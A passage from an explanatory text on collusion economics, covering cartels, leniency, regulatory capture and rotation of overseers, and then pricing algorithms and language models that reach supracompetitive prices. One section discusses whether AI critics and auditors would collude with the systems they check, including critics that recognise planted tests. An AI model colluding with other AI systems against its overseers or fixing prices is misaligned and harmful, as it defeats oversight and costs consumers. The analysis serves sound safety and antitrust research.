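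If a sudden price fall arouses suspicion too, the penalties can instead hold the cartel together. Suppose steady prices attract no attention in the two-firm example, but undercutting leads to detection and a fine of 5 with probability 0.2. Undercutting then gains 1 less, and the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion falls from 0.5 to one third. Harrington proves more generally that if steady prices carry no risk of detection, and the fear of cheating would otherwise have kept the price below the monopoly level, antitrust law eventually leads the cartel to charge more than it would have without the law. If steady prices also carry some risk, the law could raise or lower the price. An overseer that reacts mainly to abrupt changes in behaviour may therefore make it riskier to stop colluding than to continue.

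Colluders might also persuade an overseer to tolerate them. In a model by Martini (2005), the cartel avoids investigation by signalling that its collusion is moderate and will stay that way.

### Leniency for the first to confess

Many competition authorities waive the fine for the first cartel member that reports the others. A firm can then undercut its partner and report the cartel in the same period, for a payoff of 14 whatever the risk of detection. At p = 0.2, colluding is worth 13.6, which is more than undercutting without leniency (13) but less than undercutting and reporting. Leniency therefore lowers the highest detection risk at which the cartel can survive from about 0.23 to 0.19.

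That gain is modest, and at p = 0.1 leniency alone doesn't tempt either firm to report. The authority would have to add a reward of about 3.9. But a firm can also be driven to report by fear that its partner will. If it stays silent while its partner reports, it gets 3 − 5 + 9 = 7. If it reports as well, with an even chance of being first, it expects 9.5. Each firm therefore does best to match its partner, whether the partner reports or stays silent. New management at either firm could upset the trust that keeps both silent.

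Leniency can also help a cartel by lowering the fine its members expect if they are caught. Suppose the authority offers leniency only after opening an investigation, and each firm expects an even chance of being the first to report, so the expected fine falls to 2.5. At p = 0.3, colluding is then worth 13.4 and undercutting 13.25, so a cartel that the full fine would have broken up just survives. Motta and Polo (2003) weighed this drawback against the extra evidence that such reports give the authority.

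Evidence from real cartels is hard to interpret because nobody can count the undiscovered ones. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, studied cartels that the US Department of Justice discovered before and after it strengthened its leniency programme in 1993. Discoveries rose soon after the change and then fell below their earlier level. We would expect this pattern if the programme first exposed existing cartels and then deterred new ones, whereas a fall alone could mean that cartels had learned to hide better. Other changes in enforcement or the economy might also have contributed.

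### Overseers who take a share

Tirole (1986) analysed a hierarchy in which a principal employs a supervisor to report on an agent, and the agent can pay the supervisor to hide damaging evidence. If the evidence would cost the agent 10, the agent will pay up to 10 for silence, so the principal has to offer the supervisor at least 10 for reporting it. If secret payments lose half their value, for example because the supervisor can't spend them openly, a reward of 5 is enough. The principal can therefore offer a smaller reward when side payments are harder to make.

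Models of this kind usually assume that the supervisor and the agent can enforce their deal. Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, instead models capture as the result of repeated dealings, in which a regulator and an interest group keep their promises to secure future favours. The model offers an explanation of why regulation becomes less efficient as an agency ages, and suggests replacing regulators before the relationship matures.

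But replacing overseers may not prevent collusion if the other party stays the same. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, model a permanent firm that faces a new expert at the regulator in every period. The firm promises lenient experts a well-paid job afterwards, and each new expert can see whether it hired the lenient experts who came before. A secret bribe leaves no such public record, so the firm may prefer to offer jobs.

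A simplified version shows how far the promise can go. Suppose a product earns the firm 10 per period but causes damage of 30 in a fifth of periods, and only the expert can tell when. Without evidence of danger, the principal allows production, because the expected damage is only 6. Let w be what the firm overpays a lenient expert. Breaking the promise saves w once, but the firm loses an average of 0.2(10 − w) in every later period because experts stop hiding evidence. With a discount factor of 0.9, the promise is credible when

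$$w \le 9\times 0.2\,(10-w), \qquad\text{or}\qquad w \le 6.4$$

To prevent capture, the principal has to pay more than 6.4 for each report of danger. If the firm's discount factor were 0.5, 1.7 would be enough. The required payment doesn't depend on the length of an expert's posting.

De Chiara and Schwarz recommend banning only the experts who reported no danger from joining the firm. This removes the reward for leniency and still lets experts who reported danger take their skills to industry. They cite evidence that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them, and that those patents received fewer citations. But they also cite a study in which more accurate credit-rating analysts were more likely to move to the banks whose securities they rated, so hiring a former overseer doesn't prove capture.

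### Rotating officials and auditors

*Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (Abbink, 2004) used a laboratory experiment to test replacing officials, after the German government had decided to rotate staff in sensitive posts. In each of 30 rounds, a participant playing a firm could pay a fee of 2 talers, the experiment's currency, to offer an official a bribe of 1 to 9 talers. If the official accepted, they received three times the bribe, but there was a 0.3% risk of discovery, in which case both players lost all their earnings and were excluded from the remaining rounds.

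The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid each player 36, and a manipulated one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 and took 3 from each of the 16 other participants. With a bribe of 6 and a manipulated decision, each player ended with 48.

Abbink's working paper of 1999, *Staff Rotation*, compares 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with 54 new participants who changed partners at random every round:

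| | Fixed pairs | New partner every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Manipulated decisions | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Average payoff per round, in talers | 29.59 | 32.22 |

Officials also returned the favour less often after receiving an offer. Both differences were statistically significant, but rotation did not eliminate bribery. In theory, even fixed pairs should not have colluded, because collusion unravels when the players know which round is last. Rotation evidently weakened trust or habit more than the kind of calculated threat in the models above.

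Later experiments broadly agree about how rotation affects officials, but not about how it affects firms. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to returning favours. Rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned favours less often when they faced strangers. German participants playing firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes.

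Abbink's experiment leaves out the drawbacks of rotation, including the need for training and the loss of familiarity with the work. These drawbacks are central to the dispute over whether companies should have to change their audit firm every few years. In an experiment by Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001), compulsory rotation made auditors less willing to bias their reports in management's favour. But Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent reporting by US companies was more likely in the first three years with an audit firm, and found no sign that it became more likely with long tenure. US law didn't require those companies to change auditors, and a company planning fraud may choose to switch, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of inexperience.

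Short postings make it harder for a cartel to collude with its auditor, but they can make it easier for the cartel's members to collude with each other. Suppose an experienced auditor detects the cartel in the earlier example with probability 0.3 and a new one with probability 0.1. Rotating auditors every period makes them hard to recruit, but it also keeps the probability of detection at 0.1, where the cartel is stable. A developer who replaces a monitoring model faces the same tradeoff if the new monitor has to learn what deception looks like, unless the old monitor's records can be used to train it.

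### Whether AI systems would collude

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued since his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that people could get trustworthy answers from AI systems that they don't trust individually. Some systems would propose plans and others would criticise, test or audit them. The obvious worry is that the critics would side with the proposers. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, lists six conditions that tend to disrupt such collusion. The models above support each one, but only up to a point:

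| Condition | Support | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Many actors | Ten firms sharing a market need a discount factor of 0.9, and two need 0.5 | Among anonymous partners, punishment spreads so fast that numbers matter little |
| Collusion fails unless everyone joins | Under leniency, one report exposes the whole cartel | Colluders may be able to leave out the likely defector |
| Diverse histories and opposed objectives | If one side loses exactly what the other gains, they have nothing to share | Partly opposed objectives leave room for a deal |
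| Limited communication | Firms that can't talk may fail to agree again after a change | Punishment needs only visible actions, and a public hiring decision can serve as a message |
| Single decisions, with little observation | Without future dealings, nobody can threaten punishment | The experts of De Chiara and Schwarz serve only once, and Abbink's strangers still colluded |
| No shared knowledge of the situation | Green and Porter's firms must all see the same signal | An expert may need to know only how the firm treated earlier experts |

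The second condition interacts with enforcement. Bos and Harrington (2014), in *Competition Policy and Cartel Size*, find that competition policy makes the largest stable cartels smaller, because some small firms no longer join. But it can make the smallest stable cartels larger, which can raise prices.

Adding more actors makes collusion less likely only if they decide independently. Ten critics who would each join a cover-up with probability 0.9 will all join about 35% of the time if they decide independently, but 90% of the time if they all decide for the same reason. Copies of one model are the extreme case of shared reasons, and Drexler accepts that a developer should treat them as a single source of information for some purposes.

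Making each decision a one-off is harder than it looks. Drexler proposes using fixed models that answer each question without memory of earlier ones. An evaluator that keeps learning from the strategy's behaviour doesn't meet this condition, because earlier interactions have changed its parameters. Freezing the evaluator meets the condition but also gives training time to find the evaluator's flaws.

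Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the approach for systems much more intelligent than people. He argues that if twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think that people could prevent it. The systems might find a method that nobody foresaw, or they might predict one another's behaviour and cooperate with any system that they expect to cooperate in return. The repeated-game models don't cover this second possibility, because it requires neither future interaction nor punishment.

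Drexler replies that this claim covers all possible groups of capable systems, and that nobody has stated the assumptions behind it. He claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. He adds that a system can be competent at a task without pursuing goals of its own across many tasks. Yudkowsky concedes that some groups wouldn't cooperate, and that relatively weak systems trained by gradient descent might be among them. But he doubts that systems that weak could protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler thinks they could, because they could still excel at bounded tasks such as engineering design and searching for weaknesses in defences.

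The economic models support Drexler on the narrower question, since in them collusion depends on certain conditions and can fail even when every party would gain from it. But a developer needs to know whether a particular group of systems meets those conditions, not just that some safe arrangement exists. As with a pool of judges, agreement among the critics can't establish this. Planting known errors would catch critics that approve everything, but not critics that can recognise the test.

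## Collusion learned by algorithms, and what breaks it

Models of cartels assume that the members know what a price war would cost them. Pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error start out knowing nothing about their market, yet in simulations they often end up charging well above the competitive price. Researchers mostly agree that this happens but disagree about what keeps prices high. The cause affects whether replacing one of the firms would lower prices.

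### How Q-learning works

Most of this research uses Q-learning, which stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action, the algorithm observes its reward r and the next situation s′, and updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here δ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the current estimate is 5.6. If the firm earns 0.3 and its best estimate in the next situation is 6, the term in brackets is 6, and the estimate rises to 5.66.

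The algorithm usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by picking one at random. Enough exploration leads it to the best strategy in a fixed environment, but this isn't guaranteed when a rival is learning too.

### High prices without instructions to collude

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had pairs of Q-learning algorithms set prices for two competing products. Each product costs 1 to make. The price is about 1.47 in the one-shot Nash equilibrium and about 1.92 under monopoly. Each algorithm chooses among 15 prices and remembers only the last price each firm set, so it must estimate the value of each price in 225 situations, or 3,375 values in all.

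In the main experiment, the share of random prices falls from about two thirds after 100,000 periods to 2% after a million. A session ends when neither firm's strategy has changed for 100,000 periods, which usually takes between 400,000 and several million periods.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% at the Nash equilibrium to 100% at monopoly. The average was 85% in the main experiment and between 70% and 90% across their learning settings. Collusion weakened with three or four firms but remained substantial.

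Calvano and colleagues then forced one firm to undercut for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and both prices gradually returned to their earlier level. They interpret this as a punishment that the algorithms had learned. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 pairs and found the same pattern. The rival's price fell in 99% of pairs, by an average of 0.30 from about 1.78. On average, undercutting raised the firm's immediate profit by 0.035 but reduced its discounted later profits by 0.208. It was unprofitable overall in 92% of pairs.

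Two control experiments support the punishment explanation. Firms without memory can't punish, and their profits were only slightly above what rounding prices to the grid could explain. Punishment shouldn't deter impatient firms, and lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 cut the profit measure to 16%, of which rounding could explain about 12 percentage points. But in an experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), which Calvano and colleagues cite, impatient algorithms without memory raised prices more than patient ones with memory. High prices alone are therefore poor evidence of punishment.

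In 2021, the same researchers tested whether collusion survives when firms can't observe each other directly. Two firms chose quantities while demand varied at random, and *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes the result as similar collusive behaviour. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, call the effect of the noise modest, and in their own version of the experiment noise only partly reduced collusion. Noisy signals like those in Green and Porter's model therefore did not restore competition.

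### Threats, matching errors, or neither

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) offers an explanation of collusion that doesn't rely on threats. In the pricing game from the discussion of repeated games, each firm earns 3 if both set the high price and 1 if both set the low price. A firm that undercuts alone earns 5, and its rival earns 0. Suppose each algorithm keeps one profit estimate per price, remembers nothing about its rival and cares only about current profit.

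While both firms set the high price, each estimates its payoff at about 3. Occasional experiments with the low price earn 5, so the estimate for that price rises until one firm switches. The other soon follows, and both then earn 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate of 3.5 for the low price falls below 3 within three periods. The estimate for the high price changes little because the firms rarely try it. Both firms therefore return to the high price at about the same time, and the cycle repeats.

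Each firm overvalues the high price because its estimate comes mostly from periods when its rival also set the high price. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the two firms' errors spontaneous coupling. The coupling disappears if the algorithms update their estimates for all actions at the same speed. For example, each firm could calculate in every period what the price it didn't set would have earned. The low price always earns more against the same rival price, so both firms would learn to set it.

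Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, show that prices can stay high even when one firm uses a no-regret learning algorithm and the other chooses its prices to suit that learner. Suppose customers pay up to 1 and buy from the cheaper firm, and production costs nothing. Firm 2 charges 1 half the time and 0.49 the other half, whatever firm 1 does, so its prices can't be a threat. Firm 1 earns 0.495 on average if it charges 0.99 and sells half the time, but only 0.48 if it charges 0.48 and always sells. A no-regret learner therefore moves towards 0.99. Customers then pay 0.74 on average, although ordinary price competition would push the price towards zero.

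These explanations make different predictions about what happens when a firm gets a new rival:

| Explanation | New rival, learning switched off | New rival, learning continues |
|---|---|---|
| Learned threats | Prices stay high only if the firms' rules for punishing and forgiving fit together | Prices recover if the firms learn rules that fit |
| Coupled errors, without memory | Little changes, because neither firm reacts to its rival | The errors may fall out of step and later line up again |
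| A learner and a firm that prices to suit it | Little changes, for the same reason | Prices stay high if the new rival also prices to suit the learner |

### Swapping the partner

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, directly tested replacing an algorithm's rival after training. Firms usually train a pricing algorithm before using it in a market, so the rivals it meets there are not the ones it trained with. The researchers used a market like Calvano and colleagues', with 20 prices and eight production costs between 1 and 1.7. They trained 250 pairs of algorithms at each cost level and then matched algorithms from separate runs.

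They designed demand so that the Nash and monopoly profits were the same at every cost level. A change in the rival's costs therefore altered the prices needed for collusion, but not how much the firms could gain from it. They measured profits on the same scale as Calvano and colleagues, with 0 for the Nash equilibrium and 1 for monopoly:

| Test | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| Original partner, after training | 0.70 to 0.87, depending on cost |
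| Partner from another run, same costs, learning off | About 0 on average |
| Partner with different costs, learning off | 72% lower on average than in training |
| New partner, after long further learning | Mostly restored |

With learning off, giving the new pairs more time did not help. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let the algorithms keep learning but not explore, profits were above the Nash level from the start and eventually became high again. But the original training had taken more than two million rounds on average, and relearning was also so slow that the researchers consider it impractical in a real market.

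The new partners failed to collude even when their original pairs had settled on the same high price. Two algorithms can both charge that price while reacting differently to every other combination of prices. Eschenbaum and colleagues traced these reactions and found that some pairs always returned to the high price after a disturbance, while others could get stuck at other prices. Combining one algorithm from each of two such pairs produced several possible outcomes, none of which was the original high price. The algorithms had overfitted, learning reactions that worked only with their original partners.

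This fits the earlier point about shared expectations, since firms that have learned different arrangements may treat each other's normal behaviour as cheating. The collapse therefore doesn't rule out learned threats, but it counts against coupled errors without memory as a full explanation, because algorithms that ignored their rivals would have kept their prices.

Eschenbaum and colleagues then let each algorithm see only its own last price. Training now produced high profits only at the higher cost levels, but those profits stayed almost the same when an algorithm faced a new partner. They call this robust collusion and conclude that firms could collude by agreeing on how to design their algorithms. They add that algorithms that must work with many rivals need simpler rules.

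"Robust" applies only in a limited sense here, because an algorithm that never sees its rival's price can't punish undercutting. The new partner in these tests had trained under the same restriction, so the tests don't measure what a more capable rival could gain by undercutting. When the restricted algorithms kept learning, they earned lower profits than when they stuck to their trained strategies.

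### Are the punishments real?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reached a similar result on the 15-price grid. In 2,000 random matches with learning off, their collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. The index measures prices, not profits, but if both firms charged the average price, those values would correspond to profit measures of about 87% and 21%. These are close to the figures Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report for Calvano and colleagues' own rematch, in which profits fell from 85% to about 20%. Learning stayed on in that rematch, and profits partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. That recovery would take more than a year if prices changed every hour, but could take only a few weeks if they changed every minute.

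To test whether the algorithms had learned to punish, the researchers froze each pair and forced one algorithm to raise its price. The rival cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, nearly the same response as to an undercut. In 89% of pairs, every starting combination of prices eventually led back to the same outcome. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that a return to high prices after an undercut doesn't show that the firms had been punishing it.

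These two tests are weak evidence against learned threats. The researchers acknowledge that a punishment rule may respond to any departure from the agreed price. Every starting point also leads back to the high price if both firms cut prices briefly after any departure and then resume collusion.

Stronger evidence is that better-planned deviations are profitable. For each algorithm, the researchers calculated the best possible strategy against its partner's frozen strategy. This best reply earned 17.5% more on average than the algorithm's own strategy, and both firms were already playing a best reply in only one pair. A single undercut usually loses money because the firm then returns to its old rule, but a firm that plans for its rival's reaction can profit. The high prices last because the algorithms have stopped exploring and neither firm tries such a plan.

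Calvano and colleagues had found that both firms played best replies in about half of the sessions, and that the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation covered only one-period price changes, which would reconcile the results. Training length also matters. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4%.

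In another test, the algorithms faced a grim-trigger rival that started out cooperative. Within four periods, 77% of them undercut it and set off a permanent price war. Most could not detect that a new rival would keep prices high, whatever they had learned about their original partner's reactions.

### Other ways to break the coordination

Replacing a partner is one of several changes that can disrupt these algorithms. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, find that it is hard for every firm to earn high profits when their learning settings differ. Earlier experiments changed the settings for all firms at once, which in effect assumed that competitors made the same design choices.

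Differences in ability can also prevent collusion. According to the review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), Hettich matched an ordinary Q-learner with a deep Q-learner, which uses a neural network instead of a table. The deep learner exploited the slower one instead of colluding with it. A faster learner might therefore lower its rival's profits without restoring ordinary competition.

Giving the algorithms more prices to choose from also reduces collusion. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of available prices from 15 to 200 without changing the length of training, the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23, which is still above the competitive level. They attribute the fall to the same number of experiments being spread over many more situations. More exploration can also prevent collusion. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a study in which Q-learners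 that explored enough did not collude.

These results may not carry over to real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* notes that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. Slow learning is another obstacle, since a million hourly price changes would take 114 years. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive best replies much faster, in at least some runs. Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that margins rose in local duopolies where both stations adopted algorithmic pricing, though Grondin and colleagues caution that such studies can't easily separate collusion from the adoption of better pricing models.

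### Language models and shared expectations

A language model's earlier training covers price wars, so it doesn't need a million rounds in a market to learn about them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), models setting prices in simulated markets quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on prices. The study attributes the high prices partly to the models' concern about price wars.

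Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, found that language models selling several products could also collude by dividing the market so that each dominated particular products.

Separately trained Q-learners fail to collude with new partners because they have learned different reactions. Two copies of one language model start with the same tendencies, so they may not have this problem. In the earlier example with four equally plausible agreements, firms that chose independently picked the same one a quarter of the time. If both firms use a model that picks one agreement 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, they match 52% of the time. If the model always picked the same agreement, they would match every time.

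Models from different developers may also share expectations, because they learn from similar text. As described earlier, judge models from different families tend to make the same mistakes, though less often than models from the same family. Replacing a rival's model with one from another developer could therefore disrupt collusion less than replacing one Q-learner with another.

This is an inference from shared errors and the partner-swap results, and a pricing experiment could test it. Researchers could let two models reach high prices, then replace one with a fresh copy of the same model, a model from another family, or a model with different instructions. If the expectations come from shared pretraining, prices should recover fastest with the fresh copy. To distinguish pretraining from memory, researchers would also need to vary whether the new model could read the old one's price history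 and notes.

Sharing a model is also a legal problem. Grondin and colleagues note that competitors could make collusion easier by using the same pretrained algorithm from a third party, or by agreeing on its settings. They cite a brief in which the US Federal Trade Commission argues that existing rules cover both practices. Sivachandran and Paleja recount that the US Department of Justice sued the software company RealPage in August 2024, claiming that landlords had used its pricing tools to raise rents together.

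### Penalising retaliation during learning

A regulator or developer could also change the learning rule itself. An earlier proposal, *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024), adds a penalty to the Q-learning update and finds that its proper size depends on the market. Sivachandran and Paleja instead penalise a firm for reacting to its rival's price cuts. Their method, CURB, compares the prices a firm charges after a rival's cut with those it charges otherwise:

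$$r_{\text{shaped}} = r - \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\text{prices after a cut},\ \text{prices otherwise})$$

TV is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose a firm always sets the high price after a high price, but sets a low price 60% of the time after a cut. The distance is then 0.6, so with λ at 0.2 the firm loses 0.12 per period, on a scale where its share of the monopoly profit is 1.

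With the penalty alone, both firms could still always charge the monopoly price and never react to each other. CURB therefore also gives the algorithms made-up experiences in which they undercut the rival and it doesn't retaliate. In the main experiments, each firm received five of these experiences every 100 steps.

The profit index for two Q-learning firms averaged 0.88 without CURB and fell to 0.003 with CURB at a λ of 0.2. CURB's penalty alone only partly reduced collusion, and its made-up experiences alone had almost no effect. With three firms, λ had to be 0.5 to bring the index close to zero. CURB also eliminated collusion in a market where firms choose quantities, and greatly reduced it among deep Q-learners.

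The formal guarantee is much narrower than these results. It covers two firms whose learning has settled on an equilibrium sustained by punishment. If λ is large enough, no punishment takes place in any such equilibrium. The theorem doesn't guarantee that prices will be competitive, that learning will settle, or that the made-up experiences will work.

The required λ is also far above the values in the experiments. Let R be the difference between a firm's highest and lowest profit in a period, D the discounted loss from being punished, and m the largest share of price changes that the method may misclassify. The theorem requires

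$$\lambda > \frac{R}{\varepsilon - 2m}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{(1-\delta)D}{R}$$

In this market R is about 1 and ε can't exceed 1, so the theorem requires λ to be at least about 1 even with perfect classification. With the average loss that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured after an undercut, ε is about 0.03 and λ must be above 30. The experiments succeeded with λ from 0.05 to 0.5, which is evidence for the method, but the theorem doesn't cover those values.

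Another weakness of the proof is that it assumes Q-learning will find the strategy with the highest reward after the penalty. The penalty depends on the firm's whole strategy, and it lowers the estimates for all prices equally once learning has settled. This doesn't change which price has the highest estimate, so a punishing strategy might survive.

The experiments also don't show which explanation of collusion is right. The penalty targets threats, but the made-up experiences give the algorithms regular information about what an undercut would have earned, which Banchio and Mantegazza's learners lack. A test that gave the algorithms only accurate information of this kind, for every price and in every period, would help separate the two effects. A firm that adopted CURB would give up most of its extra profit, so an authority would probably have to require it and inspect how firms train their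 algorithms.
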